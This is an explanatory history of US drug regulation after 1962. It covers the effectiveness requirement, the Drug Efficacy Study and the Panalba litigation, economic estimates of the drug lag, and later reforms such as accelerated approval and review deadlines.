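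The sponsor's duty to supply evidence continued after approval. Congress required companies to keep records of clinical experience with an approved drug and to report it as the Secretary directed, so that he could tell whether there were grounds for withdrawing approval. Even a large trial can easily miss a rare side effect. If a drug seriously injures one patient in 10,000, there is a 74 percent chance that no case will appear in a trial in which 3,000 people take it, yet there would be about 100 cases among a million later users. Companies had to report only information they "received or otherwise obtained", and the law did not itself require them to look for more.

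The manufacturing rules applied to old drugs as well as new ones. A drug was legally "adulterated" if its maker did not follow "current good manufacturing practice", even if nobody could find a defect in the drug itself. For prescription drugs, inspectors could now examine a factory's records and files, with some exceptions, including pricing data.

Antibiotics were subject to a stricter system, in which the government certified each batch. The law extended this system to every antibiotic for human use but also allowed exemptions. In deciding whether to exempt a drug, the Secretary had to consider whether its maker had produced fifty good batches in a row within 18 months.

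An advertisement for a prescription drug had to briefly summarize the drug's side effects, the conditions in which patients should not take it, and its effectiveness. It also had to give the generic name in type at least half as large as the brand name, a weaker version of what Kefauver had proposed. The FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations* notes that Congress moved authority over these advertisements from the Federal Trade Commission to the FDA. Companies needed the agency's approval to sell a drug, but except in extraordinary circumstances it could not require them to submit advertisements for approval before publication, so it usually had to object afterwards.

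### Safe and effective for what?

The law lists safety and effectiveness separately in its grounds for refusing a drug, but in practice the FDA has to judge them together, since any drug strong enough to help can probably hurt someone. A risk of fatal infection might be acceptable in a drug that puts leukaemia into remission but would be intolerable in a sleeping pill.

The U.S. Supreme Court took this view in *United States v. Rutherford* (1979), a case about laetrile, an unapproved cancer remedy. It held that the safety and effectiveness requirements could apply to drugs for terminally ill patients, because a drug is unsafe for anyone if its potential to cause death or injury "is not offset by the possibility of therapeutic benefit". Ralph Smith, an official in the FDA's Bureau of Medicine, had used nearly the same words in the 1950s.

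If safety means that a drug's benefits outweigh its risks, it depends on what the drug is for, so the FDA approves a drug for a stated use. The law ties the tests of both safety and effectiveness to the conditions "prescribed, recommended, or suggested" in the label. The FDA's refusal rule still has the same words, in the copy that CustomsMobile checked in August 2026. A sponsor who wants to add a disease to the label, or make another significant change such as a new dose, must support the change with more evidence.

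Section 505 governs which drugs a company may ship and what it may claim about them, but not what a doctor may prescribe. Once a drug is on sale for one condition, a doctor can prescribe it for another, even if nobody has tested it for that use.

### Would the law have stopped thalidomide?

Thalidomide worked as a sedative, and it would probably have passed the 1962 law's new effectiveness test in a proper trial against a placebo. Yet in the usual account, Americans learned from thalidomide that a company should have to prove its drug works.

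Other parts of the law fit the disaster much better. According to the FDA, Kefauver's bill gained provisions that the agency had drafted to prevent another thalidomide. The controls on human trials addressed how the drug had reached American patients. Under the new rules, Merrell would have needed signed agreements from its doctors, the doctors would have had to supervise the patients, and the FDA would have had records to follow when it tried to recover the tablets. Most of the patients would presumably have learned that the drug was experimental. The animal tests are a less certain safeguard, because Congress did not require tests on pregnant animals.

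The 1962 law also ended automatic approval and made approvals easier to withdraw. If Kelsey had missed a deadline, Kevadon could have been on sale in November 1961, when Lenz announced his suspicion. Under the 1938 Act, the government would then have had to hold a hearing and use questionnaires from another country to show that the drug was unsafe, while pregnant women could still buy it. Under the 1962 law, the Secretary could have suspended the approval that day. To withdraw it permanently, he would only have had to find that the drug was no longer shown to be safe.

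A good argument for the effectiveness rule is that nobody can weigh a drug's risks without knowing its benefits. FDA reviewers sometimes asked for proof of effectiveness for this reason before 1962. According to the FDA, they did so, for example, when a new drug was meant for a deadly condition that doctors could already treat.

But this practice had limits. According to the U.S. Supreme Court in *Weinberger v. Hynson, Wescott & Dunning, Inc.* (1973), the FDA told the sponsor of Lutrexin, a drug that doctors had studied in premature labour, that its studies were not well enough controlled to support its claims. The agency still let the application take effect in 1952, because the 1938 Act covered only safety. Cases like this one are a better argument for the effectiveness rule than thalidomide.

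The rule would have applied more directly to morning sickness. To list that use on the label, a company would have needed controlled trials in pregnant women. Those trials might have revealed the birth defects early, but only by injuring some of the children. A company that claimed only sedation would not have needed trials in pregnant women, and doctors could still have given them the drug.

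## Applying the law to drugs already on sale, 1962 to 1984

According to the U.S. Supreme Court, the FDA allowed 9,457 new drug applications to take effect between 1938 and 1962, and about 4,000 of those drugs were still on the market when the new law passed. The 1938 Act had not required manufacturers to show that their drugs worked. Congress treated the old applications as approved and gave the companies two years to provide substantial evidence of effectiveness. After that, the FDA had to withdraw approval from any drug that still lacked it.

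Thousands of other products, known as "me-toos", were copies or near copies of approved drugs. Their makers had filed no application of their own and relied on the first company's. The FDA's page on its review of these old drugs, *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)*, notes that the copies outnumbered the drugs the agency had cleared.

According to *FDA and Panalba* (Mintz, 1969), at first the FDA only told companies to search their files and report by September 1964 any sign that a claim for a drug was unwarranted. This relied on companies to volunteer evidence against their own products. The two-year grace period ended that October, but nobody began a systematic review until James Goddard became commissioner in 1966. Goddard had few staff to spare and thought that only the National Academy of Sciences, a private body that advises the government, could do the review.

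### Thirty panels and 16,000 claims

The Academy recruited 180 specialists and divided them into thirty panels, each covering a type of drug. The FDA's *New Drugs* (1966), an order Goddard issued that July, gave sponsors 60 days to send in the label, the formula, five to ten key references and any unpublished data relevant to their claims. Sponsors could comply without conceding that the law required them to.

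The panels reviewed existing evidence rather than running trials. They read what the sponsors sent, asked for more, searched the FDA's files and drew on their knowledge of the medical literature, according to the National Academies' *The Drug Efficacy Study* (2013), a guide to the study's archive. They evaluated each claim separately, so a drug with five uses on its label got five judgments. Two panels had about 300 heart and circulation products to review, according to the editorial *Cardiovascular Drugs*.

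A panel could rate a claim "effective", "probably effective", "possibly effective" or "ineffective". It could also rate a drug "ineffective as a fixed combination" if the drug combined two ingredients without good evidence that the combination was better than its parts. The last rating, "effective, but", meant effective with reservations. The archive has a folder on this rating under "Problems". In 1971, specialists in 18 fields re-examined the drugs that had received it.

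By June 1969 the panels had reviewed about 3,400 formulations and 16,000 claims. Only 12 percent of the drugs were effective for every use on their labels, according to the FDA, and 40 percent of the claims were rated below "effective". A typical drug had four or five claims, and a single one rated below "effective" kept it out of the 12 percent.

These figures reflect the evidence available for the drugs, so they don't show how many were useless. The panels could judge only the existing evidence, which they thought was poor in general. Before 1962, a company had little legal reason to run a controlled trial. When the FDA defended one of the ratings, it said "ineffective" was "simply a way of stating that there is no substantial evidence". Some of these drugs probably did work, but their makers had sold them for years without finding out.

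### Turning a rating into an order

The panels could only advise, so the FDA had to review each report, reach its own finding and publish it in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily record of official notices. In January 1968 the agency announced that a finding on one drug would also apply to its copies. Otherwise, one company might have lost approval for an ineffective drug while a competitor went on selling a copy.

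If the FDA found a drug effective, the sponsor had to update its old application, and anyone selling a copy had to file their own, often in a shortened form. If the FDA found that a drug lacked substantial evidence of effectiveness, the sponsor could request a hearing. The FDA withdrew approval if the sponsor did not request one or if the agency denied the request.

That left the claims rated only "probably" or "possibly" effective. The FDA let companies keep making many of them while they looked for better evidence, but doctors were slow to learn what the panels had concluded. So the agency required a prominent box on the label that listed these uses with their ratings and said that a final classification needed further investigation. Companies had until May 15, 1972 to submit new labels for drugs already covered by an FDA notice. The rule was still in force in the Code of Federal Regulations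 as *Disclosure of drug efficacy study evaluations in labeling and advertising* (2001), under which a label that omitted the panel's doubts was misleading.

A sponsor with a new drug could not have used this middle category. If its evidence showed only that the drug was "possibly effective", the FDA would have had to refuse the application, and the drug would have stayed off the market until someone ran a better trial. The sponsor had the burden of proof for old drugs too, but the default was different, because an old drug with the same evidence stayed on sale with a box on its label.

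By 1984 the FDA had found 2,225 of 3,443 products effective and 1,051 not effective, and 167 were still pending. According to the agency's own history, the program was 98 percent complete, although the pending products made up nearly 5 percent of the total. About two-thirds of the products with a final decision had been found effective, compared with 12 percent in the panels' reviews. The share was higher partly because sponsors had submitted more evidence by then, and partly because a drug could now count as effective if the evidence supported a single claim.

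### Panalba

The hardest fight was over Panalba, a combination antibiotic that the Upjohn Company had sold since 1957. It contained tetracycline, which works against many infections, and half the usual dose of a second antibiotic, novobiocin. Upjohn conceded that safer and better drugs could treat everything novobiocin treated. Herbert Ley, who had succeeded Goddard as commissioner, estimated that novobiocin gave one patient in five an allergic reaction, usually a rash. A smaller number suffered severe but temporary liver damage. Upjohn had told the FDA of 12 deaths among Panalba users, 11 of them from blood disorders.

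Many patients who took Panalba got better, as one would expect with a drug containing tetracycline. The question was whether the novobiocin added enough benefit to justify its risks. All thirty members of the five panels on infections thought that mixtures like this one should come off the market. Their chairmen explained why in a paper that the National Research Council later reprinted in its final report, *Drug Efficacy Study* (1969). The *Journal of the American Medical Association* refused to publish the paper. The association earned almost half its income from drug advertising in the journal, as Mintz points out, and the journal was running full-page advertisements for Panalba. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the paper instead.

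On December 24, 1968, the FDA announced that it meant to stop certifying Panalba and gave Upjohn 30 days to produce substantial evidence. Ley extended the deadline by 120 days, which he later called a mistake. Upjohn and another company in the same position used the time to collect almost 3,500 letters of support from doctors, while the FDA received ten letters on its side. Some of the doctors' letters repeated the companies' suggested wording, and doctors at two Illinois hospitals sent identical letters.

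In March 1969, an FDA inspector found controlled studies of Panalba in Upjohn's files. Upjohn had paid for them in 1960 or earlier and had not submitted them to the agency, although FDA rules had required it to do so in 1964 and again in 1966. One was a double-blind trial, in which neither doctors nor patients knew who was getting which drug. Among its 50 pneumonia patients, Panalba did no better than tetracycline alone. Other studies found lower blood levels of each antibiotic after a dose of Panalba than after a dose of that antibiotic by itself. Upjohn said that no valid conclusions could be drawn from the studies. This may have been true, but without them the company's only evidence for Panalba was testimonials and a few weak trials by other people.

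Ley decided to take Panalba off the market at once, without a hearing. On May 5, 1969, Upjohn's president and its lawyer went over his head to Robert Finch, the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare, in a meeting arranged by Kalamazoo's congressman. On the morning of May 9, Ley's superior phoned him to say the Surgeon General had approved the plan. Fifteen minutes later, a department lawyer phoned to say Finch wanted a hearing first, which might not have begun for four months. An hour after that, an investigator for a House subcommittee, who knew nothing about the calls, asked to see the FDA's files on these drugs. Finch agreed to open the files, which would show that he had intervened, and at 3:10 that afternoon he reversed his order for a hearing. His defenders said Upjohn had misled him into thinking the FDA had broken a promise to hold one.

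Upjohn then sued in Kalamazoo. In July the judge ruled that the company had no automatic right to a hearing, but he barred the FDA from stopping sales until 30 days after it had answered Upjohn's objections. He thought the company faced irreparable injury and that a delay would not seriously threaten public health. He was also troubled that the Academy had kept the panelists' names secret, to protect them from commercial pressure. Upjohn's lawyer called them "faceless judges". It was a fair complaint, and the Academy published all 180 names that month.

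### Why 750 million doses were not proof

The FDA issued its final order in September 1969, and Upjohn challenged it in the Sixth Circuit, a federal court of appeals. The company argued that 23,000 doctors regularly prescribed Panalba and that patients had taken more than 750 million doses of Panalba products since 1957. In *Upjohn v. Finch*, decided in February 1970, the court held that commercial success and wide acceptance by doctors "do not, standing alone," amount to substantial evidence. It quoted a warning from Bradford Hill, the statistician behind the streptomycin trial, that there is "no magical safety in numbers" in medicine.

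The court was right about this, because those doses were given without a comparison group and so could not show that patients did better on Panalba than on tetracycline alone.

Upjohn also cited three trials that had some kind of control group. In one, doctors treated bronchitis patients with either tetracycline or Albamycin-T, a combination closely related to Panalba. The FDA noticed that 9 of the 60 patients on the combination were having their first attack, compared with 3 of the 63 on tetracycline. First attacks tend to clear up more easily, so this difference favored the combination. The trial had enrolled 143 patients, but the table accounted for only 123.

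The law allowed the FDA to withdraw an approval only if it had new information, and Upjohn said there was none about Panalba. The court disagreed, partly because the unanimous opinion of thirty experts was itself new. If an expert review of old evidence had not counted as new information, the FDA would have needed a new study of each drug before it could act on the panels' reports.

Upjohn's last argument to the FDA was that a proper trial would take about two years. But Congress had set the requirement in 1962, and the company could have run three such trials, one after another, before the FDA issued its order.

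The judges found the denial of a hearing the hardest issue. Upjohn wanted a hearing so that it could cross-examine the panelists. The court agreed with Ley that "no amount of examination and cross-examination" could change what the company's studies were. A sponsor had to show it had at least one suitable study before it could demand a hearing about what its studies proved.

The FDA could not enforce its order until March 9, 1970, more than fourteen months after it announced its intention. Upjohn's sales of Panalba and its related products were about $30 million a year, so the delay allowed roughly $36 million in sales.

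### The 1970 regulation

To refuse hearings in this way, the FDA needed a written definition of an adequate and well-controlled study. It published one on the same day as its final Panalba order, without first asking for comments. A federal court in Delaware set the regulation aside for that reason in January 1970. The Sixth Circuit declined to follow that ruling because Upjohn had received plenty of notice. After taking comments, the FDA issued a revised version in May 1970, and the Delaware court upheld it.

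The regulation required a plan that stated the study's purpose, how the investigators would choose patients and confirm their diagnosis, how they would assign them to groups without bias, and how they would analyse the results. It also required a comparison, of one of four kinds:

- with a placebo, an inactive treatment that patients cannot tell from the drug;
- with no treatment, where the results are objective enough that a placebo is unnecessary;
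- with a drug that is already known to work, where it would be wrong to leave patients untreated;
- with past patients, where the course of the disease is predictable. The FDA's example was acute leukaemia in children, which at the time was almost always fatal.

The revised version was somewhat more lenient than the first. In 1969 the FDA had said that uncontrolled or partly controlled studies were not acceptable evidence. In 1970 it said that such studies could not be the sole basis for approving a claim but could support better studies. Sponsors could also ask the agency to waive some of the requirements, according to *Edison Pharmaceutical Company Inc v. Food and Drug Administration*, a later appeals court decision. The FDA still would not consider isolated case reports or "random experience".

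### The Supreme Court and the right to a hearing

Hynson, Westcott & Dunning, the maker of Lutrexin, had sent the panels a list of published articles, one unpublished study and a sample testimonial letter. It later submitted more data, but the FDA refused it a hearing and withdrew the drug's approval. The Fourth Circuit reversed the refusal, and the case went to the Supreme Court, along with several others about old drugs.

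In June 1973 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the FDA's procedure. The agency could deny a hearing to a sponsor whose submission clearly contained no evidence that met the regulation's standards, such as one with only testimonials. But the Court ruled that Hynson was entitled to a hearing on whether its evidence was substantial, because its studies arguably met those standards.

If the FDA had needed to hold a six-month hearing on each of the 1,051 products it eventually found ineffective, and could run ten at a time, the hearings would have taken about 53 years. Grouping each drug with its copies would have shortened this considerably, but the agency would still have spent much of its time on hearings for companies that had no trial to discuss.

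The Court also limited two other ways to avoid the approval requirement. Only a "new drug" needed approval, and the law defined this as a drug that experts did not generally recognise as safe and effective. A company could therefore argue that its drug was no longer new because doctors had long accepted it. The Court held that experts' recognition counted only if it rested on substantial evidence, so a company needed controlled studies for this argument too. The 1962 law also exempted some older drugs, but the Court limited the exemption to drugs that had never been subject to the new drug rules. Lutrexin did not qualify because it had gone through an application.

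The FDA's power to refuse a hearing depended on how precise its rules were. In *American Cyanamid Company v. Food and Drug Administration*, an appeals court noted that the Supreme Court had entitled a sponsor to a hearing if a regulation was too imprecise for the agency to say confidently, from the papers alone, that the sponsor had failed to meet it. The phrase "adequate and well-controlled" would have been hard to apply from the papers alone without the details that the FDA added in 1970.

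### Who gains from delay

The law required the same proof for new drugs and drugs already on sale, but companies had less reason to produce it quickly for drugs already on sale. A company waiting for approval of a new drug loses sales every month, while a company defending an old one keeps earning money as long as the dispute continues. The company with the old drug also has customers, as well as doctors who are used to prescribing the drug and may resent being told to stop. Upjohn had all of these advantages, and a congressman and a local court also took its losses seriously.

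The American Public Health Association also went to court, because the FDA was leaving drugs on sale after the panels had found the evidence for them inadequate. The case, *American Public Health Association v. Veneman*, was named after John Veneman, Finch's under secretary, who had phoned the FDA in 1969 with a proposed settlement identical to Upjohn's. In 1972 a federal district court in Washington held that the delay was unlawful and ordered the agency to complete the review within about four years. The order let some drugs stay on sale longer if there was a strong medical case for them and their makers were doing further studies.

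The suit gave the FDA deadlines that Congress had not set, but the agency did not meet all of them. It was still working through the last cases in 1984, eight years after the timetable should have ended, and some went on far longer. In April 2022 the FDA published a final decision on a group of drugs that combined a sedative with a medicine for gut spasms, under a docket dating from 1975. Its list of open proceedings still had six entries, including two for Donnatal, a drug of the same kind. FDA policy allows a drug to stay on the market while its proceeding is open.

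## What the proof requirement cost and saved, and how it was eased

Companies could keep selling old drugs during a dispute, but patients who needed a new drug had to wait for the FDA to approve it. Companies abandoned some new drugs before that stage after working out what the trials would cost. In the early 1970s economists and pharmacologists began to estimate what patients were losing, and critics of the FDA still cite their figures.

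### From 41 new drugs a year to 16

Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) made the most influential estimate. It counted new chemical entities, which are drugs made of a single compound that nobody had sold before. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. Other new products, mostly combinations of existing drugs, fell from about 298 a year to 94.

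To find out how much of this the law had caused, he needed to know how many new drugs companies would have introduced without it. He assumed that companies want a certain stock of drugs, which grows with the market, and that each year they close part of the gap between the stock they want and the stock they have:

new drugs = a + b × prescriptions + c × doctors' services − k × drugs already developed

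The equation used figures for prescriptions and doctors' services from about two years earlier, because a drug took about two years to develop. It was fitted to the years 1948 to 1962 and explained 80 percent of the variation in the number of new drugs, including a slump from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. With the figures for later years, it predicted a recovery to about 41 new drugs a year. The actual number was on average 25 lower, and he attributed the whole difference to the 1962 law.

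That conclusion rests on only 15 observations. In 1978 Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas pointed out in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* that the model includes only demand. If chemists were running out of easy discoveries, or if thalidomide had made companies and doctors more cautious, the model would attribute those effects to the law too.

### What the missing drugs were worth

Losing 25 drugs a year would do no harm if they were all useless. Peltzman therefore estimated their value to patients from the consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they did pay.

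Before the law, new drugs cost about 1.2 times as much as older drugs of the same type and took 12.6 percent of the prescriptions. He calculated that nobody would have bought them at 1.87 times the price of the older drugs. If demand falls in a straight line between those points, the surplus is the area of a triangle:

½ × (1.872 − 1.199) × 0.1259 ≈ 0.042

This figure is a fraction of the roughly $1.2 billion a year that Americans spent on the types of drug concerned, so the surplus was about $52 million. The same calculation for drugs introduced after the law gives about $10 million. Each year's new drugs were therefore worth $42 million a year less to patients than before. He treated that loss as permanent and discounted it at 10 percent a year, which gives a total loss of $420 million for each year the law was in force.

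But Kefauver's complaint was that doctors had believed exaggerated claims, and if they had, the earlier demand was too high. Peltzman reasoned that doctors would learn from experience which drugs were bad and stop prescribing them. He found that the pre-1962 drugs had the same market share, 8.3 percent, one year and four years after launch. Their prices had fallen slightly, and from that drop he calculated that patients had wasted only $0.4 million in the first year.

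His final estimate was that patients lost $300 million to $400 million a year from missing drugs and about $50 million from weaker price competition. He estimated that they saved at most $100 million to $150 million on ineffective drugs, and thought he should cut that figure by more than half. The net effect was like a 5 to 10 percent tax on prescriptions.

He rightly warned readers not to take the figures too literally. The estimated loss shrank by about a third when he ran the demand regression without weighting it by market size. His two estimates of how strongly demand responded to price differed by a factor of ten, and he used the midpoint.

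### The replies

The economist Milton Friedman publicised these findings in *Newsweek*, and in 1973 Senator Gaylord Nelson held hearings on them. According to Seidman's 1977 article *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, Nelson's staff saw the hearings as a chance to refute the law's critics.

The decline had started before 1962, as FDA officials told Nelson, and its measured size depends on the starting point. The post-1962 average of 16.1 new drugs a year is 74 percent below the 1959 peak, 61 percent below the 1951–62 average, and 40 percent below the low point just before the law. A 1985 Cato Institute review started from the 1955–60 average of 50 a year, a particularly high baseline. Peltzman's model accounts for the timing because it predicts the slump, but the only evidence that a recovery would have followed is the model's own prediction.

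The officials also said the number of important new drugs had stayed about the same for 22 years. This reply has not held up well, since Grabowski and colleagues noted that most academic lists of important drugs showed a decline, as did at least one of the FDA's own rankings.

A better objection is that, in Peltzman's own data, the share of doubtful new drugs fell by about half after the law, which is roughly what Congress had wanted. He used the American Medical Association's drug evaluations to mark every drug that might be ineffective, or no better than a cheaper one. He marked 16 of the 80 drugs from 1960–62, or 20 percent, and 9 of the 94 from 1964–70, or just under 10 percent. The difference could be chance (the probability was about 7 percent), and the sums of money were small, so he concluded that an arbitrary quota on new drugs would have done about as well as the law.

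He also left most combination drugs out of the calculation because his data on them conflicted. He assumed that patients had gained nothing from them, which he considered favorable to the law. But this also omitted whatever patients saved when bad combinations stopped appearing.

Thousands of doctors were still prescribing Panalba, Upjohn's combination antibiotic, twelve years after its launch. This is evidence against the idea that doctors learn a drug's value within four years. A study that measures a drug's worth by its sales would have counted Panalba as a success.

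### Britain as a comparison

Nelson repeatedly challenged Peltzman to name one significant drug that British patients could get and Americans could not. Peltzman mentioned practolol and oxprenolol, two heart drugs, and cited unpublished work by William Wardell, a pharmacologist at the University of Rochester.

Wardell had compared the drugs introduced in the two countries from 1962 to 1971 and found the United States well behind, a delay that critics called the "drug lag". After reviewing the medical evidence on most of the missing drugs and asking doctors about them, he concluded that Americans had lost more than they gained from their government's caution. American doctors had only one drug of practolol's type, propranolol, and could not safely give it to some patients with asthma or heart failure. From 1968 to 1972 the FDA approved no new heart and circulation drugs. Agency staff told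 Seidman that one official, who distrusted everything the companies told him, had been able to block these drugs.

The FDA took Wardell more seriously than it had taken the economists. In 1973 it had told the Senate that Americans were not going without any important drug that had been proven safe and effective. In September 1974 Richard Crout, the head of its Bureau of Drugs, withdrew that statement and said that the law's standards made some lag inevitable.

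Practolol, however, turned out to be a bad example, because British doctors found that long-term use could damage the eyes and scar the lining of the abdomen. Its maker withdrew the tablets in the mid-1970s. American patients avoided these injuries because of the same delay that kept oxprenolol from them.

Grabowski and colleagues used Britain differently, as a control group. British companies also did a lot of research and faced the same shortage of easy discoveries and the same fear of another thalidomide, but Britain did not require proof of effectiveness until 1971. The table shows how many new drugs each country's laboratories discovered and brought to their home market per million dollars of research spending, in 1963 dollars.

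| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 0.232 | 0.408 |
| 1962–66 | 0.054 | 0.232 |
| 1966–70 | 0.039 | 0.144 |
| 1970–74 | 0.029 | 0.061 |

By the late 1960s American research was producing about a sixth as many drugs per dollar as in 1960–61, and British research about a third as many. If American output per dollar would have fallen as much as Britain's without the 1962 law, then the law reduced it by a further factor of two. More careful versions of this calculation gave a factor of between 1.8 and 2.3.

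The comparison with Britain may understate the amendments' effect. Britain introduced its own safety reviews in 1963, and British companies also designed drugs for the American market, so regulation probably slowed British research as well. British research productivity fell by more than half in the early 1970s, when Britain began to require proof of effectiveness. The comparison's main weakness is that it includes only two years of British figures from before 1962.

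This is better evidence than the demand model, and it suggests that the law roughly doubled the cost of a new drug. It doesn't show whether the money was well spent, because the extra money went toward finding out whether drugs worked, and a count of drugs per dollar leaves out the value of that knowledge. Seidman quotes figures from the drug company Parke-Davis that give some idea of the scale. The company sent the FDA 27 pages about a drug in 1938, 430 about another in 1958 and about 72,000 about an anaesthetic in 1968.

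*Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020) makes another comparison, between approved uses of drugs and "off-label" uses, which doctors may prescribe even though nobody has proved to the FDA that the drugs work for them. If off-label prescribing works well, the critics argue, the proof may be unnecessary. But a drug prescribed off-label has already passed the safety review and been shown to work for at least one use, so the comparison is weak evidence about drugs that have met neither requirement.

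### Errors that nobody sees

The law's benefits are also hard to count, because nobody knows how many disasters it prevented. Seidman describes a separate attempt by Peltzman to weigh the harm from an occasional drug disaster like thalidomide against the harm from delaying major advances. The attempt was highly speculative and found no significant safety benefit up to that point. The Cato Institute (2024) quotes two drug researchers who think that even the 1962 rules would not have kept thalidomide off the market, because laboratories did not commonly use the strain of rodent that would have revealed the harm. That may be true of the tests before approval, but the law also allowed the government to suspend a drug on the day the first reports of harm arrived.

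A regulator's mistaken approvals are easier to see than its mistaken refusals. If it approves a harmful drug, doctors can identify the people who were hurt, and their families can testify before Congress. If it refuses a drug that works, patients die of the disease they already had. Few of them have heard of the drug that might have saved them, and nobody has if the company never developed it. Alexander Schmidt, the FDA commissioner, said in 1974 that the agency could not find a single congressional hearing that had investigated a failure to approve a drug, while hearings to criticise approvals had been so frequent that it had not tried to count them.

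Regulators will be too cautious if they are blamed more for harm than they are credited for benefit. If a product's benefit B is 1 and its harm H is 9, the threshold B/(B + H) allows up to a 10 percent chance that the product is bad. Suppose officials take all the blame for the harm but get credit for only a fifth of the benefit. Their own threshold is then 0.2/9.2, or about 2 percent, so they will refuse products with a 2 to 10 percent chance of being bad, even though the public would be better off if they approved them.

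Companies push the FDA in the other direction, since they notice when it refuses one of their drugs. In the 1970s the consumer advocate Ralph Nader told senators that industry pressed the agency a thousand times harder than consumer groups did. A 1977 government investigation found that FDA managers had sidelined reviewers who were tough on companies, though it blamed the managers' own views more than improper contacts with industry. But a company has no reason to lobby for a drug it has decided not to develop, so no one presses the FDA about those losses.

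### AIDS and accelerated approval

AIDS patients knew which experimental drugs they were waiting for, and many were young and well organised. On October 11, 1988, more than a thousand protesters surrounded the FDA's headquarters in Maryland to demand faster access.

The agency had already shown that it could act quickly. In the main trial of AZT, the first AIDS drug, 19 of the 137 patients on placebo died, compared with 1 of the 145 on AZT. The investigators stopped the trial early, and the FDA approved the drug in March 1987. Few drugs have such a large effect, though, and a trial that counts deaths takes years when the effect is smaller. In 1991 the FDA approved a second AIDS drug, didanosine, based largely on patients' immune cell counts.

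The agency turned this into a general rule in December 1992. Under "accelerated approval", a sponsor with a drug for a serious disease can rely on a surrogate endpoint, which is a measurement, such as cell count or tumour size, that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The sponsor then has to run a confirmatory trial to show that patients live longer or feel better.

Surrogate measures can mislead. Doctors used to give heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. Two of these drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats as intended, but when researchers tested them against a placebo, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

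Under accelerated approval, the sponsor still has to prove something before selling the drug, but it can answer the question that matters most to patients afterwards. Until it does, the drug on the market is in much the same position as the old drugs that the Academy's panels had rated "possibly effective".

Emergency use authorisation, which Congress established in its modern form in 2004, requires still less. In a declared emergency, the FDA needs only to find it reasonable to believe that a product "may be effective" and that its benefits outweigh its risks. The agency authorised hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19 in March 2020 on little evidence and revoked the authorisation in June, after trials failed to show a benefit. For the vaccines, it insisted on large randomised trials, and the first one it authorised had been tested in a trial with about 44,000 participants. The FDA can revoke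 an emergency authorisation far more easily than an approval, so a mistake need not last as long as the one with Panalba.

### Deadlines and the fees that pay for them

In 1992 Congress also let the FDA charge companies for reviewing their applications. In return the agency agreed to deadlines, at first 12 months for most drugs and 6 months for urgent ones. It used the money to hire more reviewers, and the typical approval time fell from about two years to about one by the end of the decade. If the FDA misses a deadline, the company still has to wait for approval, whereas under the 1938 Act it could start selling the drug if the agency had not acted within 60 days.

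Philipson and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that patients gained the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life from getting drugs sooner. They put the loss from drugs that companies submitted under the new system and later withdrew for safety reasons at no more than 56,000 years, less than half the lower estimate of the gain. But they calculated the gain from sales figures, as the 1973 study did, which assumes that doctors and patients were good judges of what they bought. The comparison also leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on the market.

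Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that approvals clustered just before the deadlines. Drugs approved in the two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of a later safety withdrawal, compared with drugs approved at other times. FDA staff found errors in the data, and the link was weaker once these were corrected. In 2012 Carpenter and colleagues again reported more withdrawals and severe warnings among these drugs. Drugs with difficult applications may take longer to review and also have more safety problems later, which would explain part of the pattern.

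The two findings are compatible. Most of the time saved probably came from having enough reviewers, and patients could have benefited from that even if a few rushed decisions near the deadline were worse.

### The trials that come afterwards

Accelerated approval depends on sponsors finishing their confirmatory trials. Sponsors have less reason to hurry once the drug is on sale, as did the makers of older drugs after 1962. In 2022 the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services counted 278 accelerated approvals since 1992. Trials were still incomplete for 104 of them, and 35 of those had missed their original completion date.

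Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, followed 46 uses of cancer drugs that the FDA had granted accelerated approval from 2013 to 2017. After more than five years, confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for 20 (43 percent). The FDA had nevertheless converted 29 of the 46 (63 percent) to regular approval, in some cases because the drug had improved another surrogate measure.

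Many cancer drugs are approved without accelerated approval's duty to confirm their benefit. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* reports a study of two decades of adult cancer approvals. Most were regular approvals, which do not carry that duty, and they extended a drug to new uses on the basis of surrogate endpoints.

The worst dispute was over aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug. Its maker, Biogen, stopped two large trials in 2019 because they seemed bound to fail, but later reanalysed the data and found a small benefit at the high dose in one trial and none in the other. In November 2020 ten of the FDA's eleven outside advisers said the better trial could not serve as the main evidence for the drug, and the eleventh was uncertain. The FDA still gave aducanumab accelerated approval in June 2021 because the drug cleared amyloid, a protein that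 builds up in patients' brains, and three of the advisers resigned.

Biogen priced the drug at $56,000 a year and had until 2030 to finish a confirmatory trial. About 40 percent of patients on the high dose had shown swelling or small bleeds on brain scans. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, refused to pay for the drug outside clinical trials, so hardly anyone took it. In 2024 Biogen abandoned both the drug and the trial.

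Congress tightened the rules in December 2022. The FDA can now require a sponsor to have its confirmatory trial under way before approval. Sponsors must report on their progress every six months, and the agency has a quicker procedure for withdrawing a drug. Under the old procedure, Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, stayed on the market until April 2023, although it had failed its confirmatory trial of about 1,700 women in 2019.

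### One trial or two

The 1962 law required evidence from adequate and well-controlled "investigations", and the FDA took the plural to mean at least two. Requiring a second trial greatly reduces false approvals. If a useless drug has a 2.5 percent chance of passing one trial, it has a 0.06 percent chance of passing two, or about 1 in 1,600.

Requiring two successful trials also leads to more false refusals. If a drug that works has an 80 percent chance of passing each trial, it has a 64 percent chance of passing both, so the share of good drugs that fail rises from 20 percent to 36 percent. A sponsor can avoid this by making the trials larger, but that takes more money and more patients. A single very large trial can make a fluke as unlikely as two ordinary trials can, but there is no second trial to expose a flaw in how the investigators ran it.

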